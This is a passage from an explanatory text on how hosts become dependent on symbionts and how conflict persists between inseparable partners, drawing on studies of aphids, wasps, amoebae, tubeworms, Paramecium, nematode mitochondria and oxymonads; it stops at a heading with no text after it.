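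In most animals, mitochondria pass only through the mother and rarely recombine, so they should be vulnerable to the ratchet. But Bennett and Moran report that harmful mitochondrial mutations, though common, are mostly recent and seldom spread through a whole population. In animals, strong selection among the cells that become eggs seems to remove many of them. Biologists don't know how far sap-feeding insects screen their symbionts in a similar way before passing them on. Bennett and Moran also suggest that organelles may have escaped the rabbit hole mainly because the genes that control their multiplication moved to the nucleus.

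## How hosts come to need more than the original benefit

Hosts can come to need a symbiont for things it didn't originally provide. *Buchnera* makes amino acids that are scarce in sap, but giving aphids food that contains them doesn't make up for losing *Buchnera*. Bennett and Moran report that female aphids that have lost it through antibiotics, heat or old age produce few or no young even when their diet is adequate, and that development typically stalls if *Buchnera* fails to colonise the aphid.

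Antibiotics, heat and old age can each harm an aphid directly, which complicates the comparison, but they would do so in different ways, and the outcome is similar each time. Aphid development also seems to have evolved around the bacterium, since some of the embryo's cells are committed to becoming bacteriocytes before any *Buchnera* reach them.

### Mutations that are safe only with the symbiont

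Bennett and Moran describe hosts like these as addicted to their symbionts. They argue that over 150 million years, aphids have accumulated mutations that are useful or neutral in an aphid with *Buchnera* but may be harmful without it. Selection can't remove such mutations if every aphid has the bacterium.

Suppose a host mutation raises fitness by 1% in hosts that have a symbiont and lowers it by 40% in hosts that don't. If *p* is the proportion of hosts born without the symbiont, the mutation's average effect on fitness is

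0.01 × (1 − *p*) − 0.40 × *p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 2.4%. If one host in 100 lacks the symbiont, the mutation still raises average fitness by about 0.6%, so selection favours it. Once the mutation has spread to every host, losing the symbiont lowers a host's fitness by 40%, in addition to removing the symbiont's original benefit. Genetic drift can also spread such a mutation to every host, even if the mutation has no benefit.

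The mutation can affect any part of the host's body, including parts unrelated to the symbiont's original contribution. Bennett and Moran argue that hosts can come to depend even on a harmful microbe, provided it is always present. Their example is *Wolbachia*, which spreads in many insects by interfering with the host's reproduction.

### A wasp that cannot make eggs without *Wolbachia*

*Asobara tabida* is a small wasp whose larvae grow inside fruit fly larvae. In *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001) tested 13 populations of the wasp and found *Wolbachia* in every individual. When they removed the bacteria with antibiotics, the females could not produce mature eggs. The treated wasps seemed otherwise normal. The males were fertile, and the wasps were as large and active as untreated ones.

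To test whether the antibiotic had sterilised the females directly, the researchers also treated *Asobara citri*, a close relative that doesn't carry *Wolbachia*. Its females still made eggs.

Each *A. tabida* wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis* (2004), Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues tested which strains the wasp needs. They gave wasps low doses of antibiotic, so that some lost only one or two strains, and bred four lines with different combinations from these wasps. Twelve generations later, females in all four lines had about 250 eggs each. After a full dose of antibiotic, 78 females from the same lines had no eggs.

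All four lines had kept the wAtab3 strain, because no female without it reproduced. Only eight females in the study had lost wAtab3 but still had other *Wolbachia*, and all eight were sterile. Four of them had never received antibiotics themselves but descended from wasps that had. About a fifth of untreated females also left no offspring in the laboratory, apparently because of the rearing conditions. At that rate, the chance that all eight would be sterile is about 1 in 400,000.

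The ancestors of the wasp *A. tabida* must have made eggs without *Wolbachia*. Kremer, Charif and colleagues note in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* (2012) that *A. tabida* is the only member of its genus that needs the bacterium to make eggs, so the dependence probably evolved recently.

*Wolbachia* had to become almost universal among the wasps before the dependence could evolve in the way Bennett and Moran describe. It could have spread this far without helping the wasps. If a male with either of the other two strains mates with a female that lacks that strain, about 78% of the fertilised eggs die. Females that have the strain avoid this loss, so the strain spreads. Dedeine and colleagues suggest that wAtab3 may have spread along with the other two strains, or may once have had the same effect itself. They also consider the possibility that wAtab3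 at first helped the wasps by increasing the number of eggs.

They give three explanations for what happened next, and more than one could be true:

- *Wolbachia* could do part of the work of egg production, so the wasp's own gene for that work was free to decay. Fruit flies show that this is possible. A mutation in a single gene, *Sex-lethal*, can stop a female fly from making eggs, and *Wolbachia* can restore her fertility.
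- *Wolbachia* disturbed the activity of a wasp gene, and the wasp evolved a correction that works properly only while the disturbance continues.
- *Wolbachia* produces a long-lasting poison and an antidote to it. A daughter that doesn't inherit the bacterium still gets the poison through the egg, but has no supply of the antidote.

The effect on the ovaries fits the second explanation well. Kremer and colleagues describe how removing *Wolbachia* triggers programmed cell death, the process by which animals dispose of unwanted cells, in the chambers where eggs form. *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* outlines how this could have evolved. In this account, the wasp's cells responded to infection by dying, and *Wolbachia* suppressed the response. But normal egg development needs some cell death, so the wasp evolved a stronger death signal to overcome the suppression. Without *Wolbachia*,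 the stronger signal now destroys the eggs.

The explanations differ in how easily the wasp could become independent again. If the cause is a poison, the wasp's own genes needn't have changed, and it could evolve resistance and then lose the bacterium. Dedeine and colleagues think a change in the wasp's genes would probably make the dependence permanent. That may be too strong if only one or two genes are involved, as the fruit fly mutation suggests. The greater obstacle is that partial recovery brings no advantage. According to Kremer and colleagues, cured females from a French population make no eggs, while cured females from a Canadian one make a few that soon die. The Canadian wasps are closer to independence, but neither group leaves offspring once cured.

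Like *A. tabida*, the fruit fly *Drosophila paulistorum* depends on *Wolbachia*. *Infectious Speciation Revisited* reports that the fly dies if it loses all of the bacteria, and that females with reduced numbers are less fertile.

### Symbionts that create the need they meet

In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, Sullivan (2017) collects several cases of what he calls "addictive symbiosis", in which a host seems to need its symbiont for something its ancestors did alone. Biologists can't observe what a host could do before its symbiont arrived, so he looks for symbionts that are essential to processes much older than the partnership. If nearly all animals carry out a process without a symbiont, the host's ancestors very probably did too.

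Mothers of the leafhopper *Euscelis plebejus* put a ball of bacteria into each egg. If antibiotics remove all the bacteria, the embryo develops without abdominal segments, and if they remove only some, it lacks only some of the segments. The brown planthopper has similar defects when it loses a yeast-like fungus that it inherits from its mother. Insects were forming segments long before either partnership began. Sullivan suggests that the ball was in the way at an important stage of development, that the insects evolved adjustments to it, and that these adjustments disrupt the embryo when the ball is missing.

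In filarial nematodes, which also need *Wolbachia*, early embryos without the bacterium fail to develop distinct front and back ends. The defects look the same as those in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a free-living laboratory worm, when it lacks the gene *par-1*. Without *Wolbachia*, cells throughout the filarial worm's body also die in large numbers. *Anti-filarial Activity of Antibiotic Therapy Is Due to Extensive Apoptosis* attributes the effect of antibiotics on these parasites to this cell death, so the worms' dependence on *Wolbachia* has a medical use.

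Sullivan compares this kind of dependence to the spread of bottled water. As more people bought it, demand for public drinking fountains fell, builders installed fewer, and one university in Florida opened a football stadium with none. Spectators there needed bottled water because its popularity had removed the alternative. He says the comparison doesn't apply directly to biology, but it does show how the reason for adopting something can differ from the reason for being unable to give it up.

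He also suggests that addictive symbiosis may be the rule rather than the exception. His examples make a good case that a symbiont can become essential to basic development. They can't establish that this is the rule, because he chose them to show that it happens, and nobody has counted how often it does.

### Jeon's amoebae

These dependences evolved before anyone could observe them, but the biologist Kwang Jeon saw a similar one develop within a few years in his laboratory. A strain of bacteria infected his free-living amoebae, *Amoeba proteus*, and killed most of them. In the few survivors, the bacteria settled permanently inside the cell. According to Sullivan, the surviving line later turned out to need the bacteria to live, and repeating the experiment gave the same result.

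The amoeba depends on the bacteria partly because they suppress its production of S-adenosylmethionine synthetase, an enzyme that makes a compound cells use in many chemical reactions. The amoeba survives only if the bacteria make up for the loss. Sullivan thinks the infection probably never made the amoebae fitter than uninfected ones.

If he is right, a host can very quickly become dependent on a partner that never gave it a net benefit. But the route may differ from the one Bennett and Moran propose for aphids. The bacteria suppress the enzyme, so the amoebae may have become dependent with few mutations of their own, or perhaps none. The laboratory also protected the weakened survivors. In a pond, they would have had to compete with healthy amoebae and might have died out before they became dependent.

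### A comparison of 106 symbioses

Single cases can't show which kinds of partnership tend to make hosts dependent. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, looked for patterns by collecting published experiments in which researchers had removed bacteria from a host. They found usable results for 106 symbioses, involving 89 host species and 58 kinds of bacteria. They measured dependence as the percentage of fitness that the host lost:

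(fitness with symbiont − fitness without) / fitness with symbiont × 100

The imaginary host described earlier would score 17% just after joining its symbiont (0.2/1.2) and 75% after a long association (0.9/1.2). The real experiments used different measures of fitness, such as number of offspring, survival or body size.

| Symbiont removed | Average loss of host fitness |
|---|---|
| Vertically transmitted | 52% |
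| Horizontally transmitted | 21% |
| Nutritional | 43% |
| Defensive | 28% |
| Nutritional and vertically transmitted | 61% |
| Nutritional and horizontally transmitted | 19% |

This pattern is what we would expect from the addiction account. A symbiont that passes from parent to offspring is almost always present, and a host uses nutrients in every generation, whereas a defensive symbiont matters only when an enemy is present. But the percentages include any loss of fitness, whether it comes from lacking the original benefit or from lacking something the host came to need later. To separate the two causes, researchers have to supply the original benefit in another way, as they do when they give aphids an adequate diet.

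The averages are also less reliable than they look, because closely related species tend to resemble each other. Ten similar aphids don't amount to ten independent pieces of evidence. Fisher and colleagues corrected for this using a family tree of the symbionts and, separately, one of the hosts. With the symbiont tree, they estimated that losing a horizontally transmitted symbiont reduces a host's fitness by 37 percentage points less than losing a vertically transmitted one. Under their model, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying between 68 points less and 8 points more (the 95% credible interval).

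That interval includes zero, meaning no difference. Fisher and colleagues' rule was to call a result significant only if the interval excluded zero and a second measure, roughly the share of simulated differences on the wrong side of zero, was below 5%. The results for transmission and for function both fail the first condition, whichever tree they used, but pass the second. The two measures are hard to reconcile, because in the analysis with the symbiont tree the second was only about 1%, and the interval should then normally have excluded zero. Some of the published numbers may be misprints, since in a related analysis of genome size the text and a figure caption assign the same estimates to opposite groups.

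Two further checks support the difference between vertical and horizontal transmission. When Fisher and colleagues used only experiments that had counted offspring, the interval for the difference excluded zero with the host tree, though not with the symbiont tree. It also excluded zero when they reclassified two symbionts that both parents may pass on, one of them the earthworm's *Verminephrobacter*. Transmission probably matters, but how much is uncertain. The evidence that a symbiont's function matters is weaker. Fisher and colleagues' graph compares 28 nutritional symbioses with only seven defensive ones, and they warn that researchers may have tested defensive symbionts with unnatural numbers of enemies.

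The sample also has too many insects and too few marine animals. It leaves out hosts whose symbionts nobody has managed to remove, and these hosts are likely to depend heavily on their symbionts and to inherit them. Fisher and colleagues argue that leaving them out makes the estimated difference too low. They also excluded bacteria with no reported benefit to the host, such as the *Wolbachia* strains that only manipulate reproduction, so the comparison can't show how often hosts become dependent on harmful partners.

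Even a secure correlation wouldn't show that vertical transmission causes dependence, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Dependence could instead lead to vertical transmission, because an insect that can't live without its bacteria is under strong selection to pass them reliably to its young. Or a poor diet, such as sap or blood, could favour both.

### Age and the tubeworm *Riftia*

Fisher and colleagues could date 54 of the symbioses they studied, and among these, age did not predict how much fitness the host lost without its symbiont. If hosts steadily accumulated mutations that are harmful without the symbiont, those in older partnerships should lose more. Dependence may instead evolve quickly when conditions are right, as it did in Jeon's amoebae, and hardly at all when they aren't. But the dates are uncertain, and the measure has an upper limit. Once a host leaves no offspring without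 its symbiont, it has lost 100% of its fitness, and further mutations can't increase the loss.

The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila*, which lives around hot springs on the deep-sea floor, is the best-known exception to the pattern for transmission. It gets all its food from bacteria inside its body and can't live without them, yet each generation has to acquire them from the seawater. Conversely, aphids pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their young very reliably, but removing it does them no appreciable harm.

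*Riftia* suggests that a host's dependence on its symbiont is related to how reliably the two meet. If every worm that grows up has found the bacteria, selection does no more to preserve an independent way of feeding than it would if the worm had inherited them. The bacteria, however, still live outside the worm in every generation, and Fisher and colleagues classify all horizontally transmitted symbionts as able to survive without a host. Horizontal transmission can therefore leave a host completely dependent on a partner that can still live without it.

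### When the host depends more than its partner

*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater predator, shows how much the balance of dependence can vary within one kind of partnership. It houses *Chlorella*, green algae that supply it with sugar and oxygen in exchange for nitrogen compounds. Minter, Lowe and colleagues separated the partners in five strains, one from Britain and four from Japan, to test whether each could grow alone (*Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, 2018).

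The researchers killed the algae in some of the hosts with chemicals and bright light, then watched for three weeks to make sure that the hosts didn't turn green again. They grew hosts with and without algae at seven light levels, starting from darkness, and counted the cells over two days. To test the algae, they broke open other hosts with ultrasound and grew the released algae in a nutrient solution.

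| Strain | Host without algae | Algae without host | Which partner depends on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186b | Grows slowly | Grow | Neither |
| HA1 | Grows slowly | Grow | Neither |
| CT39 | Declines | Grow | Host only |
| HK1 | Dies | Grow | Host only |
| Dd1 | Declines | Don't grow | Both |

Three of the five hosts needed their algae, but only one of the five algae needed its host. Minter and colleagues think this is because the host gains more. In earlier work on one strain, they found that living together helped the host more as the light increased, while the algae never benefited and did worse in brighter light. Selection should then preserve the algae's ability to live alone. The nitroplast and its host alga have the opposite imbalance.

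The hosts that depended more on their algae didn't grow faster with them. When grown with algae, the hosts that could also live alone had the highest maximum growth rates, and HK1, which died without algae, grew the slowest. The algae weren't useful in darkness, where none of the five strains grew with them, although two of the hosts could grow slowly without them.

Five strains are too few to show how common each arrangement is in nature, and some of the dependence may have evolved in the laboratory. Researchers collected the two independent strains in 2006 and 2010, but HK1 in 1990 and Dd1 in 1995. Minter and colleagues kept their stock cultures under a regular cycle of light and dark. If the older strains had spent decades in similar conditions, dependent hosts would rarely have faced the long darkness or loss of algae that select against dependence in a pond. Minter and colleagues say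 that testing this would take much wider sampling of wild populations.

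## Why permanent dependence does not end conflict

When two partners can't live apart, whatever kills one also kills the other, but their interests can still conflict. A host usually contains many symbionts, and each can leave more descendants by outgrowing the rest, even though all of them need the host. If the symbionts were a single individual, it would seem to have the same interests as the host, because weakening the host would damage the only place it can live.

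### Selection at two levels

Bennett and Moran describe how a selfish symbiont could spread in an insect. A mutant bacterium divides faster than the others but makes no nutrients for the host. Its descendants become a growing share of the bacteria in the insect, and therefore of those the insect passes to its young. But insects in which the mutants have replaced the other bacteria have fewer young, so selection among hosts works against the mutant.

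Suppose selfish bacteria make up 20% of the symbionts in one host and 80% in another, and leave 10% more descendants than the other bacteria in the same host. By the time the hosts reproduce, the selfish share has risen to about 22% in the first host and 81% in the second. If the first host has ten young and the second has eight, the average share among the young is 48%, down from 50% in the parents. The selfish share has therefore fallen in the population even though it rose inside both hosts. If the second host had nine young, the increase within hosts would almost cancel out the effect of the second host having fewer young.

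Selection can favor some symbionts over others within a host only if they differ genetically. West and colleagues argue that there is no conflict if the symbionts in each host are genetically identical and pass only to its offspring, since a symbiont can then reach more hosts only by helping its own host reproduce. But mutation keeps producing new variants, so symbionts don't stay identical for long. Inheritance through mothers also causes conflict. Sons usually don't pass on the symbionts, so a symbiont gains if its host has more daughters at the expense of sons. Many strains of *Wolbachia* manipulate their hosts' reproduction to produce this result.

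### A model of partners that cannot separate

The preprint *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models how this conflict turns out when neither partner can live alone. In the model, each of *N* hosts has *K* symbionts. The host and the symbiont each have a trait that depends on many sites in the genome, and each site has two possible versions, or alleles. In the symbiont, a cooperative allele provides resources to the host and a selfish allele takes them. In the host, one allele extracts more from the symbiont than the other does.

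Each cooperative allele raises the host's fitness by a proportion *α* and lowers the symbiont's fitness relative to its rivals in the same host by a proportion *β*. In each generation, a host also has a probability *m* of acquiring one symbiont from elsewhere in the population through horizontal transfer. A new variant, whether it arrives by transfer or mutation, either disappears or replaces all the other symbionts in that host within one host generation. If *K* is small, chance strongly influences which happens.

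In the simplest case, the symbiont's trait makes no difference to the host (*α* = 0), and symbionts pass only from parent to offspring (*m* = 0). Only competition within hosts then affects the trait. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the long-run frequency of cooperative alleles is

*e*^(−2*Kβ*) / (1 + *e*^(−2*Kβ*))

The term *e*^(−2*Kβ*) is the chance that a cooperative mutation takes over a host's symbionts divided by the chance that a selfish one does. With *β* = 0.001 and *K* = 100, it is about 0.82, so a cooperative mutation is 82% as likely to take over as a selfish one. The frequency of cooperative alleles is then 0.82/1.82, or 45%, which is close to the 50% that chance alone would produce.

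| Symbionts per host (*K*) | *e*^(−2*Kβ*) with *β* = 0.001 | Frequency of cooperative alleles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.000000002 | Almost zero |

Selection is equally strong in all three rows. Larger symbiont populations become more selfish because drift interferes less with selection. Horizontal transfer has a similar effect, which the formula includes by replacing *K* with *K* + 2*Nm*. Suppose a population has 10,000 hosts with 100 symbionts each, and one host in 100 picks up an outside symbiont each generation. This has the same effect as adding 200 symbionts to every host, and lowers the frequency of cooperative alleles from 45% to 35%.

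When the symbiont's trait does affect the host, selection among hosts opposes selection within them. The frequency of cooperative alleles becomes

*e*^*x* / (1 + *e*^*x*), where *x* = 2[*Nα* − *β*(*K* + 2*Nm*)]

Cooperative alleles are in the majority if *Nα* is greater than *β*(*K* + 2*Nm*). Rearranging this gives the number of hosts the population must exceed:

*N* = *βK* / (*α* − 2*βm*)

Suppose each host has 1,000 symbionts, *β* is 0.001 and *α* is 0.0001, so an allele matters ten times as much to the symbiont as to the host.

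| Hosts that pick up an outside symbiont in each generation | Hosts needed for cooperative alleles to be in the majority |
|---|---|
| None | More than 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | More than 12,500 |
| 1 in 25 | More than 50,000 |
| 1 in 20 or more | No number is enough |

Larger populations favor cooperation because drift interferes less with selection among hosts. But horizontal transfer strengthens selection for selfishness as the population grows, and above a certain rate of transfer it cancels this advantage completely. The change from exploitation to cooperation is gradual if selection on each allele is weak, but if selection is strong, a small change in population size can switch the symbiont from one extreme to the other.

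The partners in this model depend completely on each other throughout, even when the symbiont evolves to exploit its host, so dependence alone doesn't give them the same interests. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a symbiont evolves to serve its host only under a narrow set of conditions. This is more likely when symbionts pass strictly from parent to offspring, when there are many hosts with few symbionts in each, and when selection for selfishness is weak compared with selection on the hosts.

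Two complications narrow these conditions. If a selfish symbiont also causes its host to hold more symbionts, perhaps by making the host's cells larger, *K* rises and selection within hosts becomes more effective. High mutation rates can also favour selfishness. In the model, genomes don't recombine, so useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete instead of spreading together. In simulations, this sometimes turned a cooperative outcome into an exploitative one.

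### Stalemate

The host in this model also evolves to become better at extracting resources from the symbiont, as far as drift allows. With horizontal transfer, the symbiont often becomes better at taking resources from the host at the same time, and the two changes can cancel out.

Suppose each partner has 100 sites, with 50 copies of each allele at the start, and each change of allele alters the host's fitness by 0.01%. A host that evolves to extract as much as it can gains about 0.5%. If the symbiont evolves to do the same, the host loses about 0.5%. Both partners have changed greatly, but the host is no fitter than when it began and still can't leave. A biologist who saw two inseparable species exchanging resources could easily mistake this for a mutualism that benefits both.

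"No fitter" here means no fitter than at the start of the model, when the partners already needed each other. The model therefore can't show whether the original merger benefited the host. Lynch and colleagues accept that symbiosis can let two species live in a new way, as it did for many sap-feeding insects.

The model also assumes that every change that helps one partner harms the other. This rules out mutations that help both, so the model shows how a conflict would turn out but not how common conflict is. Real symbionts do have traits that seem to serve the host. Bennett and Moran note that *Buchnera* has plasmids, small circles of DNA separate from the main chromosome, that carry extra copies of genes for making some essential amino acids. The extra copies probably let the bacterium make more of these nutrients or regulate how much it makes.

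The host in the model also can't influence which symbionts win the competition inside it, though some real hosts can. West and colleagues cite legumes, which give more resources to more cooperative rhizobia, and squid, which expel bacteria that don't produce light. Such hosts could keep their symbionts cooperative even with a lot of horizontal transfer.

Hosts with this much control can also exploit their symbionts. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, describe the algae that live in reef-building corals. The same kind of algae double in number in about three days when free-living, but take 70 to 100 days in corals. The algae give the coral about 95% of what they make by photosynthesis, while the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. Slow growth doesn't prove that the algae are worse off overall, because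 the coral might protect them from dangers outside. In *Paramecium bursaria*, the algae in one strain never benefited from living in the host, but in another strain neither partner can live alone.

### How many symbionts count

The number of symbionts in a host has a large effect in the model, but the right number for a real animal is hard to determine. The bacteria that a mother passes on are close relatives, so drift is about as strong as it would be in a much smaller population. Biologists call the size of that smaller population the effective population size.

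In *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis*, Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this bottleneck from rare DNA variants in the symbionts of a single clam. They used two sequencing methods, kept the 20 variants that both detected, and compared their frequencies with simulations. They estimated about eight symbionts per host generation, with a 95% range of 1 to 17, although researchers had counted about 400 symbiont cells on each egg of a related clam. Aphids similarly pass about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells to each egg, but changes in variant frequencies between generations suggest an effective population size of only 10 to 20.

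This changes what Lynch and colleagues' formula predicts. With *β* at 0.001 and no effect on the host, cooperative alleles would have a frequency of about 3% if *K* were 1,800, but 49% if *K* were 20. With *α* at 0.0001 and no horizontal transfer, they would be in the majority once the population exceeded 200 hosts if *K* were 20, or 18,000 hosts if *K* were 1,800. The small effective population size that exposes *Buchnera* to Muller's ratchet may therefore also protect aphids from selfish *Buchnera*.

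That protection fails if a variant has a large enough advantage. Even with *K* at 20, an advantage of 10% per allele would reduce the frequency of cooperative alleles to about 2%. *Strong within-host selection in a maternally inherited obligate symbiont* (Perreau, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports strong selection among *Buchnera* variants inside aphids. In one case, a new variant outcompeted the other bacteria but had no detectable effect on the aphids' fitness in the laboratory. In another, temperature determined which variant did better inside aphids, and selection among aphids favoured the same variant. These two cases show that *Buchnera* variants compete inside aphids, but not that this competition harms the aphids.

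Aphids seem largely to control how many *Buchnera* they carry, and *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis* reports that the number differs among genetic lines and probably depends partly on how many bacteriocytes each aphid has. Bennett and Moran suggest that hosts could limit selfishness among symbionts by passing on only a few, or by keeping the ones meant for the next generation separate from the rest. Hosts might also destroy bacteriocytes whose bacteria provide too little, but as of 2015 researchers had not found insects doing this.

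### Dependent partners that are not one individual

West and colleagues treat mutual dependence and negligible conflict as separate conditions for an evolutionary transition in individuality, and some species meet only one of them. In *Melipona* bees, colony members depend on one another to reproduce, but 5% to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Some social aphids, by contrast, have little conflict, but their queens can still breed if the workers and soldiers are removed.

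Conflict can also remain over a single trait in what is otherwise one individual. A plant's nuclear genes generally raise the fitness of the whole plant, but some genes outside the nucleus make it male-sterile. Those genes usually pass only through the female line, so a lack of pollen does not reduce their transmission. West and colleagues therefore ask whether the remaining conflict is small enough to ignore. They judge that it is for mitochondria, plastids and *Buchnera*, though they are less sure about *Buchnera*. They noted in 2015 that biologists had no formal theory of what would eliminate conflict between species. Lynch and colleagues' model provides part of such a theory, in which the outcome depends on population sizes, selection and transfer.

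Partners may also become dependent before they reproduce as a unit. Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, modelled dependence and reproductive cohesion separately. In their model, hosts and symbionts can live alone or join in pairs, and each has two traits measured from 0 to 1. Obligacy is how far it gives up growing alone to grow in a pair, and adhesion is how strongly it tends to stay with its partner and reproduce in step. The partners' mutual dependence is the product of their obligacies, and their reproductive cohesion is the product of their adhesions.

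When all four traits evolved together from zero, dependence rose faster than cohesion. A change in a partner's obligacy affects its own growth directly, but a change in its adhesion has an effect only in combination with the other partner's adhesion. If both adhesions are 0.1, doubling one raises their product only from 0.01 to 0.02.

Complete mutual dependence wasn't inevitable. When obligacy evolved alone, the symbiont became fully dependent first, because it had a larger population and so produced more mutations. What the host did next depended on what happened inside the pairs:

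- If partners sometimes died inside a pair, the host also became fully dependent, provided both obligacies had started high enough.
- If partners inside a pair sometimes produced free-living young, the host became completely independent again.
- If neither happened, the host's obligacy stopped changing.

None of this began unless the environment could support enough pairs. Athreya and colleagues suggest that the number must exceed

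(rate of joining × maximum number of free-living hosts × maximum number of free-living symbionts) / rate of separating

With their usual values, this is 0.1 × 100 × 200 / 50, or 40. In their simulations, dependence evolved when the environment could support 50 pairs but not when it could support only 10.

Athreya and colleagues compared their prediction that dependence usually evolves before inheritance of the symbionts with ten real symbioses. They could neither confirm nor refute it, because the available descriptions are qualitative and cover only the present. The tubeworm *Riftia* fits the prediction, since it depends completely on bacteria that it doesn't inherit. Their model also leaves out competition among symbionts in the same host, so selfish variants can't arise in it. If dependence does usually evolve first, partners may need each other for a long time while symbionts still move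 between hosts. Lynch and colleagues' model suggests that exploitation would be especially likely to evolve during that time.

### Why organelles are rarely selfish

Mitochondria seldom seem to exploit their hosts, even though they have had about two billion years to evolve selfishness and most cells contain many of them. Bennett and Moran give two explanations.

The first is that the host controls their replication, because most of the genes for it are now in the nucleus. Many of the genes organelles have kept are for respiration or photosynthesis, so a harmful mutation in one weakens the host, and selection among hosts removes it. The smallest insect symbiont genomes, by contrast, consist mostly of genes for multiplying, reading DNA and building proteins. A mutation in one of these can directly change how fast a bacterium multiplies compared with its neighbours, which is how selfishness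 can begin.

The second explanation, for animals, is that selection in the female germ line removes many harmful mitochondrial mutations. This makes the offspring healthier straight away, so such selection can evolve without depending on benefits to later generations.

These controls sometimes fail. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can carry a mitochondrial genome called *uaDf5* that lacks all or part of four protein-coding genes and seven genes for RNA molecules used to make proteins. Worms that carry it also have normal mitochondrial DNA. In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) found that carriers respire less, have fewer young and develop more slowly. They then measured selection within and among worms separately.

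To measure selection within worms, researchers kept 30 families apart so that no family could outbreed another. They compared the share of *uaDf5*, a defective form of mitochondrial DNA, in each parent's mitochondrial DNA with the share in its offspring at three ages. Embryos had a lower share than their parents, as we would expect if selection in the germ line removes defective DNA. But the share rose as the worms grew, and by adulthood it was higher on average than in their parents.

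To measure selection among worms, Gitschlag and colleagues raised carriers of the defective mitochondrial genome *uaDf5* together with normal worms for ten generations. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight mixed populations. In populations of carriers alone, *uaDf5* stayed at around 60% of the mitochondrial DNA. The defective genome therefore has an advantage within each worm, but worms that carry it are at a disadvantage against normal worms. Gitschlag and colleagues propose that these two effects balance and allow the genome to persist.

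The worm's nucleus provides the proteins that copy mitochondrial DNA, but this doesn't prevent *uaDf5* from spreading. The copies of *uaDf5* add to the normal ones instead of replacing them, which suggests that the defective DNA escapes the worm's usual limit on how much mitochondrial DNA it makes. *uaDf5* also triggers stress responses in the worm that help the defective DNA multiply further. When worms ate a diet diluted a hundredfold, however, the share of *uaDf5* no longer rose as they grew. *Friend turned foe* adds that an energy shortage in a cell can affect all its mitochondrial DNA, normal or defective, so selection within the cell can't easily single out the defective copies.

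*C. elegans* has produced other selfish mitochondrial genomes. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) describes a genome with a deletion. This genome reached 90% of the mitochondrial DNA within cells, although it significantly reduced the worms' fitness. It arose in a mutation accumulation experiment, in which researchers keep each population very small so that selection among individuals is weak. Lynch and colleagues' model predicts the most selfishness under these conditions.

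Selfish mitochondria also occur in the wild. Clark, Howe and colleagues (2012), in *Selfish Little Circles*, report that a harmful mitochondrial deletion is widespread in natural populations of a related worm, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. It is unknown how common such cases are. *A battle for transmission* points out that biologists usually notice a selfish mitochondrial genome only if it also has a harmful mutation, and that a very harmful genome may drive its host extinct and disappear with it. The known cases may therefore leave out both the mildest and the most destructive.

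## When hosts have escaped

A few hosts have lost partners that nearly all their relatives still need. Each had to stop needing what the partner did or get it from somewhere else, so these cases help explain why other hosts can't lose theirs.

### A cell without mitochondria

Biologists once thought that some single-celled eukaryotes, such as the gut parasite *Giardia*, had never had mitochondria because their lineages branched off before other eukaryotes acquired them. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reviews the evidence against this idea, known as the Archezoa hypothesis. In 1995 Clark and Roger found genes for mitochondrial proteins in another of these organisms, the parasite *Entamoeba histolytica*. Researchers later found shrunken mitochondria, some of which make no ATP, in all the supposed exceptions.

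Cells seemed to keep these remnants mainly because of iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of iron and sulphur atoms that many essential proteins need to work. Eukaryotes normally build the clusters in the mitochondrion with a set of proteins called the ISC system, which also supplies a sulphur-containing ingredient for clusters made elsewhere in the cell. A cell that simply lost its mitochondria would therefore die.

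*Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled organism from the guts of chinchillas, has neither a mitochondrion nor an ISC system. It uses the SUF system instead, a different set of proteins also found in plastids and some bacteria. An ancestor probably acquired the genes from bacteria. The SUF proteins seem to work in the cytosol, the part of the cell outside the nucleus and other compartments. According to *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes*, researchers could not test this in *Monocercomonoides* itself, so they made yeast and the parasite *Trichomonas* produce two of the proteins, which stayed in the cytosol in both species.

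The genome of *Monocercomonoides* also suggests that it makes all its ATP in the cytosol, without using oxygen. It lives where oxygen is scarce, so it would gain little from respiration.

It is hard to prove that a cell has no mitochondria, and biologists had overlooked shrunken ones before. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for mitochondrial proteins in three species of oxymonads, the group that includes *Monocercomonoides*, and in two free-living relatives that have reduced mitochondria. A single search method found 10 of the 11 known parts of the protein import machinery in one of the relatives, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, but no convincing ones in the oxymonads. Another search, which started from the well-studied mitochondrial proteins of a different protist, found 17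 close matches that probably came from mitochondria, all of them in the free-living relatives.

Missing data can't easily explain these results, because the study's new oxymonad genome is about 98% complete by one estimate. Novák and colleagues conclude that the ancestors of these three species lost their mitochondria about 100 million years ago, when the oxymonads began to diversify. Biologists have described about 140 oxymonad species, all from animal guts, and have not conclusively found a mitochondrion in any of them. If the whole group lacks mitochondria, it has diversified successfully without them.

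### Why the new system was not enough

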